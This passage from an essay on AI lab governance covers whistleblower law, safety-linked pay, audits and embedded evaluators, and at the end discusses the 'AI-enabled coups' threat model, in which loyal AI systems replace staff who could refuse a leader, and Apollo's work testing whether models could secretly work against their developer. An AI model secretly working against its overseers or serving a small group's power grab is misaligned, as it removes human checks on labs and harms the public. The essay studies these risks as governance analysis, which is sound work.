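SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can use this protection. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A skipped test doesn't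 establish any of this, because the test was meant to show whether the danger exists.

Contractors have no protection under SB 53 unless a court decides that they are really employees. This is a large gap because labs often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. An outside tester who discovered the skipped test could report it, but the lab could then drop her from its next project.

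If the lab retaliated against the engineer, she could sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. She would first have to show that her report contributed to the lab's decision. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This rule helps most when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal. According to the state legislature's summary of the bill, published by CalMatters, an employee who wins can also recover her lawyers' fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

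SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists three further duties: the developer must give the whistleblower monthly updates, send officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports, and give all employees annual written notice of their rights. The quarterly summaries matter most here, because directors should hear of the skipped test even if the Compliance team regards it as a business decision. In January 2026, AIWI found none of these three duties in OpenAI's written policy, though OpenAI may carry them out anyway. The annual notice may also be useful, since AIWI says many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies.

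The engineer's report also has to reach someone who can use it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (July 2026) treats having an agency with the power to act on reports as equal in importance to protecting whistleblowers. California's attorney general can enforce the framework requirements but has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. The office also needs people who can understand a failed biology test. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

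### The rules in Europe and Washington

European law would probably treat the skipped test more seriously. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. Skipping a biology test could breach these duties even if no one was hurt. Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of such breaches, and this protection took effect in August 2026.

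The Directive also defines a breach unusually broadly, to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules as well as unlawful ones. If the lab had run the biology test but made the questions so easy that any model would pass, the engineer could argue that this defeated the purpose of the duty to evaluate. Few legal rules come this close to distinguishing between obeying a rule and sharing its purpose, though courts haven't yet shown how far they would accept the argument in AI cases.

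The Directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, and relatives who work in the same field and might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. This is the closest any of these laws comes to meeting the Right to Warn letter's most contentious demand. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

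The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too. But because the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, it is doubtful whether the Directive would protect her if her American employer dismissed her.

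It also doesn't cover DeepMind's staff in London, because Britain has left the EU. Since 1998, however, British law has protected workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. This may suit the engineer better than SB 53, because the British law sets no minimum number of deaths.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law in AI development, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would let them recover double back pay, and employers couldn't make them give up these rights by contract. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI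 Employees*, an advocacy report, urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, but it had not become law by January 2026, according to AIWI. Even the bill would protect the engineer for reporting the missing test only if she reasonably believed that her lab was ignoring a specific danger.

AI employees have already complained to one federal regulator, the SEC. In a letter that the Washington Post obtained in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff who spoke to federal regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they also said OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards. They could take this complaint to the SEC because agreements that obstruct reports to it are illegal. A complaint that OpenAI had tested a model badly would have been much harder to bring there, unless the company had misled its investors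 about the testing.

An employee who uses this route should not rely on telling only her manager. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who follows her employer's advice to raise a concern internally first, and loses her job before she contacts the SEC, has no retaliation claim under the Act.

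### Do protection and rewards produce more reports?

The American government pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

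In the same study, 82% of the employees identified by name said that after coming forward they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important parts of their job. Some may have decided to speak only because their relationship with the employer had already broken down.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) gives better evidence on cause and effect, because it uses court rulings that made rewards under the False Claims Act more attractive in some parts of the United States than in others. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits where the incentives had grown. The government joined a larger share of these lawsuits, and more of them ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

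Protection seems to matter as well as money. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared American states as they changed their unemployment benefits. Employees made more complaints about unsafe workplaces when benefits rose, because losing a job then cost them less. These complaints are closer to the engineer's case than fraud reports are, because they concerned physical danger and earned no reward. But unemployment benefits would matter little to someone with $1 million in unvested shares. To have a similar effect at an AI lab, a law would have to protect the shares.

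Rewards could crowd out better motives, as the fines may have done at the day-care centres in Haifa. A conscientious employee might stay silent if she thought her colleagues would see her as a bounty hunter. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Financial rewards made participants considerably more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially weaken their concern for what others thought of them. The participants had no careers or friendships at stake, so the result may not hold in a close-knit research team.

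SB 53 offers no reward, and copying the SEC's scheme into it would achieve little. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would give the engineer at most $300,000. If she thought she had a one-in-three chance of losing her $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss would be about $333,000. Larger fines would change this calculation, as would a rule that let her shares keep vesting while a court hears her case. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI employees, and public records contain too few reports to support one.

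### Secrets and trust

Labs have good reasons to worry about making it too easy to report a breach. In a statement published with its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. It forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites the importance of its technology to national security. If a report describes how a model's safeguards failed, a criminal could use the report to defeat those safeguards.

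The engineer can tell a regulator which test the framework requires and that the record of it is missing, without describing the model's design. The law also treats a confidential report differently from a press leak. A 2016 federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. If the lab broke only a voluntary promise, the engineer might therefore lack this immunity as well as whistleblower protection against dismissal.

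Employees who need advice before they decide can also use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets them put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a model of a certain kind should have had the missing test. If the expert said no, the engineer might drop the matter, and her colleagues would never have to defend themselves.

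The damage to trust is harder to prevent. Testers who expect a colleague to report every mistake may write less down and discuss their doubts only with friends, so the lab would know less about its own models. Easy reporting also helps people pursue grudges. OpenAI doesn't protect people who knowingly make false reports, but a hostile colleague can usually find something true to report.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which does not employ or discipline them. NASA removes the names before it shares the information. If a pilot reports within ten days that she unintentionally broke a rule, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, unless the violation was a crime or caused an accident. An AI lab could make a similar promise to the tester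 who skipped the biology test. If she had run out of time, she might then report it herself before the launch, and the engineer would not need to expose her.

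## Which pay, hiring and oversight arrangements keep staff and rules together?

A promise not to punish honest mistakes may help reveal that a test was skipped, but it doesn't give the tester much more reason to run the test. A lab can try to give testers that reason through pay, hire people who already have it, or have someone check the work. Much of the evidence comes from banks and other companies, because they have used most of these arrangements for longer than AI labs have.

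### Shares that depend on safety

Employees who own a large stake in a lab have a financial reason to favour fast launches. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that a lab could keep paying them in shares but release more if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had an accident. Many companies grant performance share units, which typically turn into a larger or smaller number of shares after three years, depending on results. Some companies already tie their chief executive's pay to carbon emissions or staff diversity.

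Suppose an employee holds $1.6 million of ordinary shares and $0.4 million of safety-linked shares, which she loses if anyone finds that she broke the safety framework. By rushing a test, she can bring about an early release that raises the value of all her shares by 10%. She gains $200,000. If someone discovers the breach, she loses the linked shares, which are by then worth $440,000. With a probability p of discovery, rushing pays on average when

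200,000 > 440,000 × p

which means when p is below about 45%. A tester who made her questions slightly too hard would probably face a much smaller risk than that.

The result depends on the fraction r by which the release raises the share price and the fraction s of her shares that is linked to safety. Rushing stops paying once p exceeds r/(s(1 + r)).

| Rise in share price | Chance of discovery needed if 20% is linked | If 50% is linked |
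|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 18% |
| 25% | 100% | 40% |

Linked shares therefore deter violations least before the most valuable launches, when staff are under the most pressure. In the bottom row, an employee with a fifth of her shares linked would neither gain nor lose from a violation that was certain to be discovered.

These figures assume that she cares only about money. If avoiding a rushed test is worth $100,000 to her, a 23% chance of discovery is enough to deter her. So the shares could work well on a conscientious employee, provided they don't make her less conscientious.

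Linked shares could also encourage her to hide breaches. Suppose everyone loses their linked shares when the lab breaks its framework, and she learns that a colleague skipped a test. If she reports it, she loses $440,000 for certain, but if she keeps quiet, she loses it only if somebody else finds out. A lab could avoid this by letting anyone who reports a breach keep their shares.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises two other problems. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has a lot of power over people's pay. This is normally the board or its pay committee, but a board can also drift from the mission. The chapter therefore favours an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

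The other problem is timing, because a biased model may embarrass a lab within months but some dangers may take years to appear. If the employee's breach has a 60% chance of coming to light eventually, but only a 30% chance of doing so before her shares are released, rushing still pays. The lab could hold back the shares for longer, but according to the chapter, this would put off applicants.

The chapter also describes two kinds of debt that would let a lab raise cash to pay its staff instead of giving them shares. A lab doesn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets agreed social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. In both cases, employees who still own shares would lose money if they pushed the lab away from its mission.

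Such debt would have to be very large to affect anyone's behaviour. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, repaying a $12.5 billion bond would cost shareholders about 1% of the value of their shares, or $20,000 for an employee with $2 million in shares. According to the chapter, enough investors would probably not lend on these terms. Somebody would also still have to decide whether the lab had abandoned its mission.

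### Deferred bonuses and clawback

Banks have tried to solve the timing problem by deferring part of a bonus for several years, so that they can cancel it if the deal that earned it goes wrong, and by clawing back money they have already paid. From 2015, British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for seven years after awarding them.

The case for deferring pay draws heavily on the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When the banks collapsed, the executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held but kept what they had already taken, so they could have profited from a strategy that ruined their employers.

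*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse. The chief executives generally hadn't sold their shares beforehand, which suggests they didn't see the danger coming. Deferring pay may restrain someone who knows she is taking a risk with other people's money, but it does little to restrain someone who sincerely thinks there is no risk. If AI researchers who want a fast launch mostly believe it is safe, deferring their pay is unlikely to restrain them much.

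Bonus targets can also undermine these rules. *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?*, published by the Bank of England, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between investments under different bonus schemes. The threat of losing a bonus reduced risk-taking, but the effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to hit a high target to earn any bonus. A lab that defers bonuses but pays them only if a model launches on time might have the same problem.

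Clawbacks can come late, as they did at Wells Fargo, an American bank. Branch staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in 2013. By the time regulators fined the bank in 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees. The board didn't take back a further $75 million from two former executives until 2017. The sales targets had affected staff every day for years before that penalty. One case can't show how many other executives the threat of clawback has deterred, because there is no record of breaches that never happened.

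A lab that tried to claw back pay would face practical difficulties that banks don't. It couldn't easily reclaim shares that an employee had already given to charity, and many of Anthropic's staff have promised such donations. It would also need to define the offence narrowly. OpenAI's former exit terms, which put people's vested shares at risk if they criticised the company, were in effect a clawback that discouraged them from speaking about safety problems.

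### Hiring for the mission

Pay would matter less if staff already wanted the outcomes the rules are meant to produce. The envelope-stuffing experiment described earlier suggests that people work harder when they share a mission, at least on a dull task. But it is hard to tell which applicants share a lab's mission, since any of them can read about it on the lab's website and claim to share it in an interview.

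Safety-linked shares might help a lab screen applicants. An applicant who expects to cut corners should value them less than one who doesn't, so a lab could offer a choice between, for example, $400,000 of ordinary shares and $500,000 of linked ones. Choosing the linked shares would be only weak evidence that an applicant doesn't plan to cut corners, because some might choose them while confident that nobody would catch them. No lab is publicly known to have tried this.

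A lab that hires only people who believe in its mission risks having staff who think alike. Suppose five reviewers read a draft risk report, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If they share an assumption that hides the flaw, that chance could be as high as 30%, the same as with one reviewer. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff shared one such assumption, that no rival would be as careful.

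Labs may therefore do better to select staff for careful work than for agreement about what the lab should do. A tester who thinks the fear of AI catastrophe is exaggerated but can't stand a badly designed experiment could be very useful, particularly in a team that doesn't share her view. But she may stop being careful if she decides the test is pointless.

### Professional codes

Unlike doctors, AI researchers have no professional licence that they could lose for breaking rules. A doctor asked to falsify a record can refuse by telling her manager that she would lose her licence. This reason to follow the rule comes from her profession rather than her employer, so she keeps it when she changes jobs.

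In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview from before ChatGPT, the philosopher Rob Reich compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" who has discovered its powers but not yet learned restraint. He contrasted it mainly with research on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, helped bring researchers and their professional societies together, and they agreed not to use it on human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a researcher later edited human embryos, other scientists shunned him, no journal would publish his work, and China imprisoned him. Reich said almost nobody could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had shunned them over a model.

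The CRISPR agreement didn't stop that researcher, but it must have made it harder for others to follow him. It also helped that the forbidden act was easy to describe. "Don't edit human embryos" is much clearer than "don't release a model with inadequate safeguards", and AI researchers disagree about what counts as adequate. Reich argued that a code in one company achieves little if the practice continues elsewhere. A useful code for AI would therefore probably have to start with a few acts that researchers at every lab would condemn, such as faking a safety test.

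Written principles alone seem to do very little. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in ethical dilemmas at work. They showed some participants the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, but those participants gave much the same answers as the rest. However, the participants had nothing to lose by ignoring the code, whereas medical codes get much of their force from the threat of exclusion from the profession.

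Reich's other model was the institutional review board, a committee that has to approve research on human subjects before it begins. Stanford HAI has tried something similar by making an ethics review a condition of applying for its grants. A researcher then has to think about possible harm before she gets the money, when she can still change the project easily. A lab could likewise require an ethics review from staff who request computing power.

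### Whom safety staff answer to

A tester's next promotion may depend on a manager who wants to launch, even if she is careful and well paid. The usual remedy is to have safety staff report to someone with no launch target and to let them take disagreements to the board.

Wells Fargo gave the chief risk officer of its branch business too little independence. According to the directors' own investigation in 2017, she reported mainly to the head of that business, who was responsible for the sales targets, and the bank's central risk staff had little authority over her. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared large American banking groups and found that those with stronger, more independent risk departments before the 2008 crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to give their risk staff power, so the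 comparison doesn't show how much a reckless bank would gain by strengthening its risk department.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice separately from the product teams, but its members serve one-year terms, and the company's leaders might not reappoint someone who keeps recommending delays. This limits the group's independence. Fixed terms of several years, or appointment by the board, would reduce this pressure on members with little downside for the company.

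Internal auditors check whether the people who run the tests and give opinions on launches have followed the rules. They do neither job themselves, and they usually report to a committee of the board. In the case of the skipped biology test, an auditor would compare the tests the framework requires with the records of those that staff ran, and wouldn't need to wait for a complaint. But if she owns shares in the lab, she has the same financial reason as a tester to find nothing. Paying auditors only in cash would remove that reason.

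### Compliance reviews by outsiders

Outsiders may find it easier to trust a reviewer the lab doesn't employ. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a reviewer could check whether a lab follows its own framework. It distinguishes this from judging whether the framework is good enough. A lab could therefore pass a compliance review with a framework that requires almost nothing.

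Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors things they haven't told senior managers. A credible review could also reassure rival labs that the reviewed lab is keeping its promises, which might ease the pressure on them to cut corners.

Outside oversight also carries security risks. One study counted 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In the best-known example, someone used a weakness found during a security review to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Labs have similar reasons to be nervous about showing outsiders their models.

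No single kind of firm seems well suited to reviewing a lab's compliance. The four big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about the most advanced AI. METR and Apollo Research know a lot about AI, but as of 2025 they had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also propose that a lab delay some of its launches until it complies in key areas; otherwise, a bad review would only embarrass the lab.

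Vague wording is as much of a problem for reviewers as for regulators. Where a framework says the lab "may" ask outside experts for advice, Homewood and colleagues recommend requiring the lab to consult them if a test produces a specified result. A reviewer could then check whether the lab did so.

### Why employees hold back from reviewers

A reviewer depends on staff in much the same way as a board does, and staff may leave things out. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons:

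- Employees fear that managers or colleagues will punish them, or think that speaking up won't change anything.
- They want to protect their pay, and may silently agree as a group not to mention a problem.
- They worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that someone could use against the company in court.

The danger of group silence seems particularly relevant to labs. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to be dishonest together when they shared a reward. They point out that a launch, or a rise in the lab's value, could act as a shared reward. Everyone in the room with the reviewer may own shares and know that the others do too.

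Staff can have rational legal reasons not to speak openly in a review. If an engineer tells a reviewer that her team knew about a danger and did nothing, a court may later treat her statement as evidence of negligence. A lab could hire a law firm to conduct the review, since communications with lawyers are often confidential. Staff might then speak more freely, but the public would probably learn less.

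Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and clear instructions about what staff may tell a reviewer. They also mention bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. The bonuses could easily backfire, because a team that earns one when the reviewer finds nothing wrong has another reason to withhold information. Rewarding staff for disclosing problems would be safer, as long as the payment isn't large enough to make creating problems worthwhile.

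Clear instructions are the easiest of these measures to adopt and may be among the most useful. They let an honest but cautious employee talk without first consulting a lawyer. They don't help someone who is afraid of her manager; she needs the interview to be private.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

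The main argument for putting evaluators inside a lab is that testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident happened long before a final model was ready for outside testing. A model's danger also depends on the procedures and norms around it, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every use and what staff do when one raises an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing seems right.

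Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Staff may discuss anything with METR except model design, customer data and legally privileged material. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

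METR is the only outside evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes three tiers of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work with less access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of a risk report on automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly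 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. An outside reviewer could evidently disagree in public with the company about whether its own rule had been triggered. But the disagreement became public nearly four months after the date in question, too late to affect what staff did with those models.

A longer study METR published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a reader may still have to take on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive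 and could help other developers go faster. He also said the study was separate from the commitment to embedded evaluators. His argument about speeding up competitors is reasonable, though a lab could use it to withhold nearly anything interesting about its research.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will have access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

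In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four assessors were good choices and that the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI gets the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Oversight also depends on resources. When METR's team investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it considered less reliable than people.

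One of Apollo's terms bears on whether staff will speak. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The term protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But if an engineer tells Apollo that her team shortened a test, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, managers will learn that somebody has talked. They won't have many people to suspect, because OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo may meet. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for the test records first.

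Lack of access may also limit auditors less than it seems. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing", because labs don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying any model as safe, but a much weaker one to a compliance review, because an auditor can check whether staff ran a required test without knowing how well the test measures danger.

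### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted by CNA see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. The best evidence for this concern comes from factories in India.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the plants had reported a suspicious number of plants as just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit, and the plants in that group then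 cut their pollution. Because the new rules changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

The comparison isn't perfect, because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. But it relies on labs for access to their models, and a lab that dislikes a report could invite another evaluator next time. Another difference is that others can repeat a pollution auditor's reading, which is rarely possible for a judgement about AI risk. Still, letting a third party, such as Anthropic's Trust or a government body, choose from a list of qualified evaluators would put very little burden on the labs.

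A law could at least stop a lab from cancelling its reviews. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which makes outside review harder to drop than it would be under a voluntary accord. But a legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't make the auditor independent, as audits in Gujarat showed.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments license several private bodies to set standards and certify labs that choose to join. A certified lab would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies would examine the whole company, including its internal processes, because individual models change too fast for rules about each one. Losing the certificate could be expensive for everyone with shares, so staff would share a financial reason to keep to the standard, but also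 to hide breaches from the certifier. And since labs could choose between certifiers, the certifiers might compete by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but nobody has tested the scheme.

The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Motive it acts on | What it needs in order to work | Use at AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-linked shares | Wish for more money | A trusted judge, a good chance of discovery, no penalty for reporting | None publicly known |
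| Deferral and clawback | Fear of losing past earnings | Narrowly defined offences and money still within reach | None publicly known for safety breaches |
| Debt that penalises leaving the mission | Shareholders' wish to protect their stake | Lenders who accept low returns | None publicly known |
| Hiring for the mission | Belief in the purpose of the rules | Evidence of sincerity, and some colleagues who disagree | Labs advertise their missions, but the weight they give them in hiring isn't public |
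| Professional code | Standing among fellow researchers | Shared rules across labs and a real threat of exclusion | No licence or binding code |
| Separate reporting line | Less fear of a manager with a launch target | Secure appointments and access to the board | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Internal audit | Expectation that someone will check | Auditors with no stake in the launch | Anthropic promises internal reviews of its reporting policy |
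| Outside compliance review | Expectation of a check, and willingness to confide in an outsider | Precise rules and staff who can speak safely | Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to it by 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators | Willingness to confide in someone outside the hierarchy | Broad access, enough time and freedom to publish | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI on narrower terms |
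| Audit duty or certification | Fear of penalties or of losing legal protection | Auditors whom the lab doesn't choose | Illinois has an audit law; Ball's scheme is only a proposal |

A lab would probably combine several of these arrangements, and the order in which it introduces them could matter. If it linked pay to safety before it had reviewers whom staff trusted, employees would learn to hide problems, and later reviewers would find it harder to get them to talk. Before linking pay to safety, the lab could make problems more likely to be discovered by appointing trusted reviewers and promising that nobody would lose shares by talking to them.

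## What changes when AI systems do the staff's work?

Performance pay, mission hiring and private interviews with reviewers all rely on a person running the test and knowing what happened. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. This could remove some of the motives for cutting corners, but also a check on management that no charter or safety framework mentions.

### A check that nobody wrote down

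A chief executive who wants to launch a model without the required tests needs help from staff. Someone has to skip the tests, someone else has to write a report that hides the gap, and people on neighbouring teams will probably hear about it. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, or tell the board or a regulator, because the plan can't go ahead without them.

The same is true of states. Wolfgang Kapp seized the government quarter of Berlin with rebel troops in March 1920. He gave up within days, after many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank denied him money, and a general strike paralysed the city.

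This check protects whatever the staff care about, which may not include the lab's governance rules. Google employees used it against a weapons contract in 2018, and OpenAI employees used it in 2023 against a board that was acting within its legal powers.

A breach is generally more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 92% with 50 people (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and about 23% with five. The 92% figure is probably too high, because real colleagues influence one another and a team whose members all own shares may keep quiet together. But a manager planning a breach would still prefer to involve five people rather than 50.

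### The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research nonprofit Forethought, ask what happens when leaders no longer need all these people. They are mainly concerned with attempts to seize control of a country, and they count the heads of AI companies among those who might try. Their argument has roughly these premises:

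1. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do these people's work.
3. Whoever controls the AI systems could make them loyal to a few leaders, and not to the law or the institution's rules.
4. If those few also had better AI than everybody else, others might be unable to stop them.

They conclude that a small group could do things that would once have required the consent of thousands. Breaking a safety framework is much less serious than a coup, but the first three premises apply to it too. A manager who wants 50 employees to skip a test has to persuade all of them, but if 50 copies of one AI model do the testing, the manager may only have to change one set of instructions. In the calculation above, the 50 copies would count as roughly one person.

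Staff check a chief executive partly through what she expects them to do. If she never proposes a plan because she expects them to rebel, nobody will see them prevent it. The objection that staff were never a reliable check therefore underestimates their influence, though some evidence supports it. In 2024, OpenAI's testers squeezed their work into a week to meet a launch date, and as far as anyone knows, none of them refused.

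Another objection is that losing this check might strengthen the written rules. OpenAI's board lost in November 2023 because the company couldn't operate without its employees. If AI systems had done most of the employees' work, their threat to leave for Microsoft would have been weaker, and the directors might have prevailed. But this would depend on who controlled the systems in practice, because part-time directors with the legal right to give orders can still depend on the managers who hold the passwords.

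The third premise is also questionable, because AI systems can refuse too. Labs already train their models to turn down some requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want labs to train them to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. A model that reliably refused to falsify a test result would be like an employee whom nobody can bribe or dismiss. But the people who trained the model can retrain it, so its refusal protects the rule only if no one person can train that refusal away.

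A lab would still need chips, investors, customers and a government that tolerates it. These outsiders could do a lot to stop a coup, but much less about a skipped biology test, because they won't know about it unless somebody inside tells them.

### How much of the work AI does

The second premise is partly a question of fact, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure measures lines of code that go into production. Anthropic considers it conservative because some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically rather than written by people. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports a more recent figure from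 the company's stock market filing: Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September.

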